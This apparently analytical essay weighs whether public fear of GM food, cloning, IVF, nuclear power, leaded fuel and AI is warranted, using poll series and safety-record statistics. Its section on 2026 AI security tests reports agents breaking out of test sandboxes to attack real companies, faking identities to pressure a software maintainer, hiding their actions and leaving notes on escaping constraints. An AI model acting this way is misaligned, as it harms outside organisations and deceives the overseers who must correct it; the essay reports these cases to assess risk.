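The EU's main GM rules date from 2001, before scientists could make small, precise changes to a plant's own genes. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old rules also covered plants changed in this way. The European Commission proposed looser rules for these plants in 2023. The EU adopted the new rules on 17 June 2026, and they will apply from July 2028.

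The new law puts gene-edited plants into two categories, as the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from the GM rules. Their seed bags must carry a label so that farmers can choose, but food made from them needs no special label. All other gene-edited plants are in category 2. They still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels, and each country may ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot be in category 1, however small the genetic change.

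This does soften the rules, but only narrowly. It came 25 years after the original rules, which still apply to older kinds of GM crop. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also points out that the EU still has no route for approving gene-edited farm animals or microbes.

The law is weak evidence that the public has changed its mind, because politicians relaxed the rules while few people were paying attention. In 2025 only 37% of EU citizens had heard of new biotechnology in food, such as gene editing, and 9% picked it as a top worry. Organized opponents were still paying attention, and in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics said the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

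### Human cloning since Dolly

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. Pollsters asked Americans about human cloning almost at once. In CNN/Time's *America* (1997), a poll of 1,005 adults, 93% called it a bad idea and 69% said the possibility scared them. *Nine in 10 Americans Oppose Human Cloning* (Carroll, 2001) reports that 88% called it morally wrong in a Gallup poll that month.

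Gallup has asked about the morality of cloning almost every year since 2001. The table shows selected years.

| | 2001 | 2010 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning humans is morally acceptable | 7% | 9% | 16% | 9% |
| Cloning humans is morally wrong | 88% | 88% | 81% | 86% |
| Cloning animals is morally acceptable | 31% | 31% | 40% | 27% |
| Cloning animals is morally wrong | 63% | 63% | 57% | 64% |

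Americans' acceptance of human cloning rose nine percentage points from 2001 to 2018, then fell seven points by 2026. With samples of about 1,000 people, both changes are too large to be chance, but the net rise of two points could be. In all 25 surveys, at least 81% called human cloning wrong.

Acceptance of animal cloning jumped in 2018, a few months after Chinese scientists announced they had cloned monkeys, and dropped back the next year. It fell to a record low in 2026, but that may have had little to do with cloning. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of birth control and gambling also reached record lows that year.

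Cultural cognition can't explain opposition to human cloning, because Republicans and Democrats are similarly unlikely to accept it. In 2001, more than 80% of both religious and non-religious Americans opposed it.

Ronald Bailey's prediction that most people will accept cloning once a healthy clone is born remains untested. But people's reasons for opposing cloning suggest that a healthy baby would persuade fewer of them than he expects. *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* (Jones and Carroll, 2001) describes a poll of people who thought human cloning was a bad idea. About a third gave religious reasons, 22% said it would interfere with individuality, and 22% feared that people would use it for questionable purposes. Only 14% said the technology was very dangerous, the only one of these objections that a healthy clone could weaken.

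### Why opposition lasted

Many researchers think people reject GM food because it does nothing obvious for them. The first GM crops mostly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and a shopper could not see or taste any difference. In its simplest form, the argument is that people accept a product if:

b > p × h

Here b is what the user gains, p is the chance of harm the user fears, and h is how bad that harm would be. If a GM loaf costs and tastes the same as an ordinary one, b is zero, so even a tiny doubt is a reason to buy the ordinary loaf. Safety studies can reduce p, but not to zero. A person with diabetes who needs insulin from GM microbes gains so much that the same doubt hardly matters.

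Medical genetic engineering is a good test of this explanation because it uses techniques related to those behind GM food, and pollsters have asked the same public about both. In 2010, 64% of EU citizens approved of gene therapy, which treats inherited disease by altering a patient's genes, and 58% approved of putting human genes into pigs to grow organs for transplant. In 1996, Europeans had been more critical of such transplants than of GM food.

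The wording of the survey questions exaggerates the gap in support between medical and food biotechnology. The medical questions let people approve on the condition of strict laws, and most supporters chose that answer. Only 11% approved of gene therapy without special laws. Even so, Europeans did not object to altering genes in general. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* reports that between 2002 and 2005, support rose for medical and industrial biotechnology while opposition to GM food persisted in most countries.

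The comparison also weakens the idea that distrust of regulators kept the opposition going. BSE may well have helped start the fall in support for GM food. But by 2010 the crisis of confidence of the 1990s was no longer dominant, according to the European Commission report, and support was still falling. In 2025, around 70% of EU citizens trusted their national authorities and the EU's institutions on food risks. Those who distrusted the EU were only slightly more likely to pick GM ingredients as a top worry (29% versus 24%). Distrust of food regulators might not affect views of medicine, but this explanation would still have to account for the many Americans who thought GM food unsafe without having lived through Britain's BSE crisis.

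The effect of choice is harder to separate from that of benefit, because patients usually get both. They know what the treatment is and can refuse it, while Americans ate GM food without being asked. Surveys from the 1980s to 2000 found broad American support for labelling it. The British tomato purée offered choice and a low price, and people bought it, but one product is weak evidence. Labels alone evidently don't win people over, since European law required them for years while support fell.

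Campaigners may have made more people worry about GM food, and their focus on food could help explain why medical uses of genetic modification didn't cause the same alarm. We can't test this with the polls, because they don't show who heard the campaigns. But opposition can last without a long campaign. Nearly nine in ten Americans rejected human cloning within days of hearing about Dolly, and about as many reject it today.

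Lack of use only partly explains why public concern about a technology lasts. It fits human cloning, which has no satisfied users to defend it, and GM food in Europe. But Americans ate GM food for two decades and became more worried. Using a technology seems to reassure people only if they know they are using it and benefit from it.

The medical comparison therefore best supports visible benefit as the explanation, though that explanation has limits. In the 2010 European survey, interviewers described apple trees with a gene from another species that would need less pesticide. Among people with an opinion, 37% thought the apples would be safe, compared with 27% for GM food in general, but support was only six points higher (33% against 27%). When the gene came from a wild apple, support rose to 55%. The promised benefit was the same, so the source of the gene must account for most of the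 extra 22 points. People seem to care about how far a technology departs from nature as well as what they get from it. The EU's new law similarly distinguishes changes that conventional breeding could have made from those it could not.

Some uses remain unpopular even when they offer a large medical benefit. *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2016) found that 59% of Americans wanted regulators to approve gene therapies. But only 26% thought it should be legal to change an unborn baby's genes to prevent serious disease, and only 11% to improve intelligence or appearance. In 2001, only 20% of Americans thought that helping infertile couples have children would justify human cloning, although IVF had won wide approval by helping such couples.

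## Safety records and when it was right to stop worrying

The level of public concern is a poor guide to whether people have good reason to relax. Americans grew more worried about the environmental effects of GM crops while scientists were finding no substantial harm. They also lost interest in nuclear war while the weapons were getting more destructive.

Fading concern counts as warranted normalization only if it follows evidence that would have revealed the feared harm, had it been real. A safety record provides such evidence if it passes four tests:

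1. The fear named a harm that someone could observe. "Trains make passengers ill" qualifies, while "trains are unnatural" does not.
2. Someone looked for the harm, in enough cases and for long enough to find it.
3. The worst case was limited or reversible, so that people could afford to learn from a failure.
4. The safeguards of the quiet years stayed in place, or someone showed that they were unnecessary.

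A technology that fails one of these tests may still be safe, but its record alone can't show it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every trial of a technology has the same chance, p, of causing a certain harm, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the risk:

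p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is about 3/n.

| Record without the feared harm | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% a year |
| 81 years (no nuclear weapon used in war, 1945 to 2026) | 3.6% a year |
| 1,000 healthy births | 0.3% per birth |
| 10,000 healthy births | 0.03% per birth |

The limit is the highest risk reasonably compatible with the record, not a best guess. If the chance of a disaster were 26% a year, there would be only a 5% chance of ten years without one. But ten years without a disaster are very weak evidence against a risk of 2% or 3% a year, just as the years without nuclear war after 1963 were weak evidence against a small yearly risk of one.

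The formula also applies only if the technology stays the same. Suppose a company ran 1,000 trials without harm but switched to a more powerful version after the first 990. The new version has had only ten trials, so its limit is 26%, not 0.3%. The company can combine the two records only if it has another reason to think the new version is no more dangerous than the old one.

Harms that develop slowly cause a similar problem. If a thousand people use a product for five years and stay healthy, that is no evidence about a disease that takes 30 years to appear.

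### What follow-up studies of IVF children found

Critics of IVF warned of birth defects, which doctors could check for. James Watson predicted "a lot of mistakes", and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe in 1971 after reviewers raised the risk of birth defects. *A Baby Named Louise* (Long, 2026) reports that Louise Brown had more than 60 tests in her first days, and that a television documentary showed her naked to prove that nobody was hiding an abnormality.

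About 4% of children have birth defects even without IVF, so researchers had to compare IVF children with others to learn whether it was safe. *Perinatal outcome in children born after assisted reproductive technologies* lists the main reviews of such studies. One review found birth defects in 5.7% of children born after assisted reproduction and 3.9% of other children. A study needs about 2,200 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

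Most of the large studies found that birth defects were between 30% and 70% more common after assisted reproduction. The critics were partly right, although an increase of about two children in 100 is far from the disaster they predicted. The treatment may not have caused the whole increase. *Reproductive genetics and health* points out that infertile couples tend to be less healthy than others, and their children may inherit some of their health problems.

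IVF also changed after the first births. In the 1990s clinics began to use ICSI, in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg. The healthy children of the 1980s were conceived before this change, so they were not evidence that ICSI was safe. *Congenital anomalies observed in children conceived through assisted reproductive technology*, a review of later studies, found that birth defects were more common after ICSI than after ordinary IVF.

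The evidence on later childhood is mostly reassuring. *In vitro fertilization and long-term child health and development* followed Japanese children born in 2010 and found that those conceived by IVF did no worse on most measures. But *Imprinting Disorders and Epigenetic Alterations in Children Conceived by Assisted Reproductive Technologies* reports that in some other groups, IVF children were twice as likely to have high blood pressure, even after researchers allowed for their parents' fertility problems. Louise Brown, the first person conceived by IVF, is only 48, so nobody yet knows how people conceived this way fare in old age.

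In July 2025, UNSW's *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (2025) reported so many births that a common and severe defect would have been obvious. Defects would also have harmed one child at a time, and clinics could have stopped if they had seen too many. People were right to stop fearing that IVF would produce badly deformed babies. The smaller risks are still a good reason to keep following the children, as Nordic researchers do in *Cardiovascular disease, obesity, and type 2 diabetes in children*, which uses national registers that cover births since the 1980s.

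### Trying to cause the harm on purpose

By early 1978 scientists had completed more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA, with no sign of harm to people or the environment. On its own, this record was not very reassuring, because it was consistent with a risk as high as 1.2% per study, and laboratories were about to do thousands more.

The worst case was also much less limited than a birth defect. Grace imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that precautions halve the rate. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they only delay its destruction by about a month.

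Biologists therefore needed evidence without waiting for an accident, so in the late 1970s they tried to produce the harm deliberately. NIH researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into laboratory *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself was. Infectious disease specialists also agreed almost unanimously that K-12, the strain most laboratories used, could not settle in a healthy person's gut or become dangerous by picking up a piece of foreign DNA. Biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the combinations they had made were less novel than they had thought.

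This evidence gave NIH good grounds for loosening its guidelines. Grace reports that the *E. coli* strains designed as a safeguard to die outside the laboratory were hardier than their makers believed. That makes the clean record slightly more reassuring, because the public came to no harm despite having less protection than biologists assumed.

Biologists had good reason to relax about accidents with the E. coli strain K-12. But the experiments tested only a few organisms and can't show what would happen if someone tried to make a dangerous one.

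### Transplants and nuclear power

The first harm people feared from heart transplants was that the patients would die, which surgeons could easily observe. Surgeons transplanted about 100 hearts in 1968, and most of the recipients died within months. Today about nine in ten American recipients live for at least a year. The retreat from the operation in the 1970s and the later return of confidence both followed the evidence.

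Survival rates can't show whether surgeons were taking organs from living people, which was the other fear. In 2010 American neurologists reviewed the medical literature and found no published case of an adult who had recovered after doctors correctly applied the standard criteria for brain death. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a donor can't recover once a surgeon has removed the organs, and a mistaken diagnosis might therefore go undetected. Rules that make doctors repeat the tests, and keep the transplant team out of the decision, should stay even if another 50 years pass without a scandal.

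Nuclear power has caused deaths, so the useful comparison is with other ways of making electricity. The table gives estimates by the research website Our World in Data, which include deaths from accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is about what 100,000 American homes use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
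| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure depends on how many deaths to blame on Chernobyl, which experts still dispute. Our World in Data counts 433, and another 2,314 at Fukushima, most of them from the stress of evacuation. But reactors had produced about 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, so even 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl would raise the figure only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, well below the figure for gas.

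People who fear that reactors routinely kill their neighbours can stop worrying. The average is less helpful to someone who fears a rare catastrophe. The world's reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released very large amounts of radioactive material. That is one such accident for every 10,000 years of operation, which implies a chance of roughly 4% a year somewhere in the world with about 440 reactors running. This estimate is crude, since designs and rules have improved after each accident. But those rules are part of the reason for the good record, so the record is not an argument for dropping them.

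### Leaded gasoline and asbestos

People can also get used to a technology that is seriously harming them. In 1923 American companies began selling gasoline that contained tetraethyl lead, which stopped engines from knocking. The next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and several cities banned the fuel. The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee examined about 250 men, found no clear cases of lead poisoning among drivers, and saw no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed, and most people thought little about it for the next 40 years.

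The committee had looked for harm in too few people and for too short a time. Even if all 250 men had been in perfect health, the upper limit on the risk would have been 1.2%, or more than a million people in a country of 115 million. The members knew their evidence was limited. They warned that longer use might reveal damage they could not yet see, and asked the government to keep studying the question. Instead, the companies that profited from lead paid for most of the research.

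They had also looked for the wrong harm. Lead lowers children's intelligence at doses much too small to make them visibly ill. Almost everyone was breathing it, so researchers had no unexposed children to compare them with. After the country began removing lead from gasoline and food cans, the drop in blood levels showed how much Americans had been absorbing. The average fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

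Investigators found the harm from asbestos early. In 1930 British government inspectors reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. New rules limited the dust in asbestos factories but did little to protect builders and shipyard workers, and asbestos use grew for decades. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that men who had worked for 20 years or more in the dustiest parts of one factory had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually takes more than 30 years to develop, and it was still killing over 2,000 people a year in Britain two decades after the ban.

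Both products were cheap and useful, and their victims were hard to see. A child who lost a few IQ points to lead looked like any other child, and a builder who died at 65 had last handled asbestos in his thirties. The visible benefits that seem to win people over to a technology can therefore make them accept a dangerous one as readily as a safe one.

### What security tests of AI found in 2026

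Some of the harms people fear from AI are much easier to test for than others. A researcher can check whether a hiring program discriminates by changing only the name on an application. The gravest fear is that people will permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than they are, and nobody can run repeated trials of that because even one failure would be unacceptable.

People can still learn something about a disaster that would be too harmful to repeat. Grace suggests measuring something closely tied to it, as climate scientists measure carbon dioxide. For loss of control, one such measure is whether an AI system goes beyond its instructions when doing so would help it finish a task.

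In 2026 several systems did this during tests of their hacking skills. Most of these tests required a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In July an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out many steps on its own) used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the attacker stole internal credentials but the company saw no sign of tampering with its public models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, later found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI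 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The attack prompted the AI company Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real computer systems. Early in its written reasoning, the model noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later concluded that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Meta disclosed a similar case, and Willison (2026) notes that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

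Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer in charge into approving it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

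These incidents show that models can attack outsiders and deceive people without anyone asking them to. They also show that an absence of complaints proves little, since two of the three organizations Claude broke into had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, so their clean results were weak evidence of safety.

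The incidents do not show how often AI systems behave this way in ordinary use. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. Most of the difference between 21% and 0.004% probably comes from the conditions. AISI gave the agents a hard task and an open connection, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. One agent also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

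The incidents also don't show that the models had goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign that Claude wanted anything beyond finishing its exercise, or that it tried to hide what it had done. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has already corrected itself once. In July it thought the models had mostly been misled by their instructions, but after a longer investigation it decided that they had ignored strong evidence that their targets were real. Other agents have concealed their actions. In AISI's tests, an agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report on 44 incidents at four companies, which included attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

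Newer models may be safer. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But they did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

The testers had also switched off filters that protect the public. Anthropic thinks the filters on its released models would have blocked all three attacks it first disclosed. If so, people's trouble-free everyday use of AI is evidence about AI with those filters, and gives no reason to remove them.

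### Are fears of AI repeated false alarms?

Sceptics can point to warnings about AI that did not come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing program, because it feared people would use the program to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Later warnings can look like the same mistake, or like advertising, to someone who remembers this. The incidents of 2026 have not persuaded everyone. Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, argues in *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that the story of a "nefarious rogue-agent" misses the point, because OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent and removed its safeguards.

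Shipper is right that these conditions matter, but customers want agents to be persistent, and safeguards can fail. Some of the behaviour also went beyond persistence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the attack on Hugging Face.

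The GPT-2 episode is good evidence that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but poor evidence about the danger of systems that can hack into companies. Healthy IVF babies in the 1980s were similarly poor evidence about the safety of ICSI.

A warning can also be reasonable and still not come true. Grace notes that the biologists who urged caution about recombinant DNA did not necessarily think disaster was likely. If experts correctly warn that each of ten independent disasters has a 10% chance of happening, there is still a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none will happen. A run of false alarms should lower people's trust in those who raised them, but by less than it might seem.

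The sceptics have a stronger complaint about warnings that name no date and no observable sign. If someone says that AI will eventually escape human control, and treats every year without a disaster as a prelude to one, no safety record could count against the claim. A warning that the next model will break out of a sealed test environment is much more useful, because testers can check whether it is true.

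## What polls on AI have shown since 2021

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for more than a few years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that most surveys measure opinion at a single moment, so it is hard to tell whether it is changing. The repeated polls are therefore the best evidence on whether people are getting used to AI, and nearly all of them are American.

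### Concern jumped in 2023 and has stayed high

Pew Research Center has the longest series on people's overall feelings about AI. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The figures come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
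|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and early August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December poll. Over the following months, millions of people tried chatbots, and prominent researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. The polls can't show which of these had more effect.

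Pew changed its description of AI after 2021, but that change does not explain the 14-point jump in concern, which came between two polls that asked the same question. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the new wording was already in use by December 2022, when concern was only one point higher than in 2021.

Concern in Pew's polls has stayed within two points of 51% since 2023, neither fading nor continuing to rise. The share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does "more harm than good" varied more, dipping to 31% in 2025. Someone who had seen little harm from AI by then could have said so to Gallup and still told Pew they were uneasy about its spread. But on both questions, Americans were about as negative in 2026 as in 2023.

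The Annenberg Public Policy Center also ran a panel survey, which interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, keeping 93% of its original sample. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country changed little, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many people must have given a different answer the second time, and their changes mostly cancelled out. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may never have had a firm opinion.

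### Young people and Democrats became more worried

Pew's national figure has stayed steady, but concern has risen substantially in some age groups and fallen substantially in others. The table shows the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
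| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The popular claim that concern about new technology fades fits the older group but not the younger one, even though adults under 30 grew up with smartphones and are the most likely to have tried AI.

Most of the rise in concern among 18–29-year-olds must have come from young people changing their minds rather than from new people entering the age group. About a quarter of the group turns over in three years. If everyone who stayed in it had kept the same opinion, around 94% of the newcomers would have had to be concerned to lift the figure from 42% to 55%.

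Gallup found the same trend. The share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. In Annenberg's survey, the share of under-30s expecting a negative effect fell from 53% to 47% between spring and summer, but each sample included just over 200 young people, so the drop could be chance.

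The political parties have swapped places in how concerned they are about AI. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in Pew's 2021 and 2023 polls. The next table combines that gap with figures from Pew Research Center (2025) and Roser.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
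|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | About 46% | About 59% | 50% | 49% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by about the same amount among Republicans, which is another reason the average has changed so little. Republicans' concern fell over a period when their party won back the presidency and the new administration promoted AI, so party loyalty may have contributed. But Democrats had already become much more worried by 2023, when a Democrat was president.

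The seven-point gap in 2026 is smaller than in 2021, but questions about severe risks divide people more. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov has also repeated a question about AI ending humanity. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned (42% and 45%), according to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

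This looks like the start of the divide that cultural cognition theory describes, but the public doesn't yet clearly trust either party more on the issue. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight.

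### Do people worry less once they use AI?

The share of Americans who use chatbots at least occasionally rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew figures in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026). Over the same two years, concern in Pew's series went from 51% to 52%. Both use and concern are far above their 2021 levels, so concern has not so far faded as AI has become more familiar.

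Within any single poll, however, the people who use AI most are the most positive about it. In March 2026 YouGov asked Americans how they expected AI to affect society.

| Experience of AI | Share of adults | Expect mostly or entirely positive effects | Expect mostly or entirely negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22% | 39% | 26% |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 14% | 51% |
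| Have only seen others use it | 17% | 4% | 62% |
| Neither | 14% | 2% | 60% |

Other pollsters found similar gaps between people who use AI and people who don't. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of frequent users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month.

People who like AI have more reason to use it, so comparing users with non-users doesn't show that use calms people. The same comparison misled commentators on nanotechnology. YouGov's figures on politics suggest that some people try AI and then choose not to use it regularly. People who call themselves very liberal are more likely than the very conservative to have ever used AI (71% against 61%), but less likely to use it regularly (18% against 28%).

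The national trend can't rule out a calming effect from using AI either, because the effect would be small and hard to see. In YouGov's poll, about 61% of people who had never used AI expected negative effects, compared with about 43% of those who had. If use caused this whole 18-point gap, and 16% of adults became users between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting negative effects should have fallen by about 3 points (0.16 × 18). A few worrying news stories could easily have cancelled that out. So use may reassure people a little, but not enough to outweigh whatever else has been worrying them.

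Comparing users' and non-users' views of AI over time can mislead, because people move between the groups. In Annenberg's two surveys, the share of non-users who expected AI to have a negative effect rose from 46% in spring to 54% in summer, while among frequent users it fell from 34% to 29%. Over the same period, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month grew from 16% to 21%. If some disappointed users had stopped using AI, they would have made the non-users more negative and left the remaining users more positive, even if no one's opinion of AI had changed during those months.

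### Why people in rich countries worry more

Americans who use AI a lot are less worried than other Americans, but the pattern reverses across countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup found people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Both patterns can be true because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides how much they use AI. Neither comparison proves that using AI makes people more or less worried.

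People in most of the world are more positive about AI than Americans are. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as especially nervous countries. Americans were the most likely of any nationality in the survey to think AI would make their economy worse.

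In April 2026, King's College London found in a separate survey that 48% of people in the UK would rather avoid technologies based on AI and 41% were afraid of AI. Only 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

Some of the contrast may come from the samples. Ipsos polls online, and in several poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, so they may expect to do well out of AI. American workers were also less likely to tell Ipsos that AI had saved them time at work (49%, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries). Visible benefits seem to have helped medical biotechnology win the acceptance that GM food did not, and they may also help explain the differences in attitudes to AI. Ipsos offers another explanation, that AI feeds an existing American belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful".

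People can feel good about AI and still have specific worries about it. A Pew survey of 37 countries found that more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

### Fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe

Concern about AI covers very different fears. The most common is about work, and it is growing. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, found a rise from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

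People are less worried about their own jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Ipsos found that American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally, although they were gloomier about the job market as a whole.

Fear for jobs probably explains much of the rise in concern among the young. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose by 12 points in Pew's polls, while their overall concern rose by 16. But job fears can't fully explain how concern changed, because among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72% while overall concern fell by nine points. Perhaps people nearing retirement can expect a bad job market without feeling threatened by it.

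Fear of catastrophe is harder to measure because the results depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Six months earlier, YouGov had found 41% concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race.

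The news may account for part of that gap, since AI agents attacked real companies in the months between the two polls. But agreeing with YouGov's question also requires a stronger belief. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sincerely be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" humanity and still not be worried that a technology *will* wipe it out, so the 73% doesn't measure how many Americans expect a disaster. YouGov also didn't name AI, and about 14% of its respondents took neither side, compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's.

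A series with constant wording avoids this problem. YouGov first asked about AI ending humanity in 2023, when 46% of Americans were concerned. A commenter in the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* thought the wording probably biased that result. If so, the bias should affect later polls similarly, so the trend is more reliable than any single result. Concern has since risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, so it has probably increased overall.

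When Quinnipiac asked people in September which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

A rule that addresses one fear may do nothing for another. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour before its release won't protect a translator whose clients switch to it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. A poll question about "regulation" alone can't show which of these goals people have in mind.

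### How much support for rules depends on the question

Large majorities of Americans want AI restrained in some way, but how large depends on the question.

| Poll in 2026 | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% |
| Quinnipiac, March | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% |
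| Annenberg, June–July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% |
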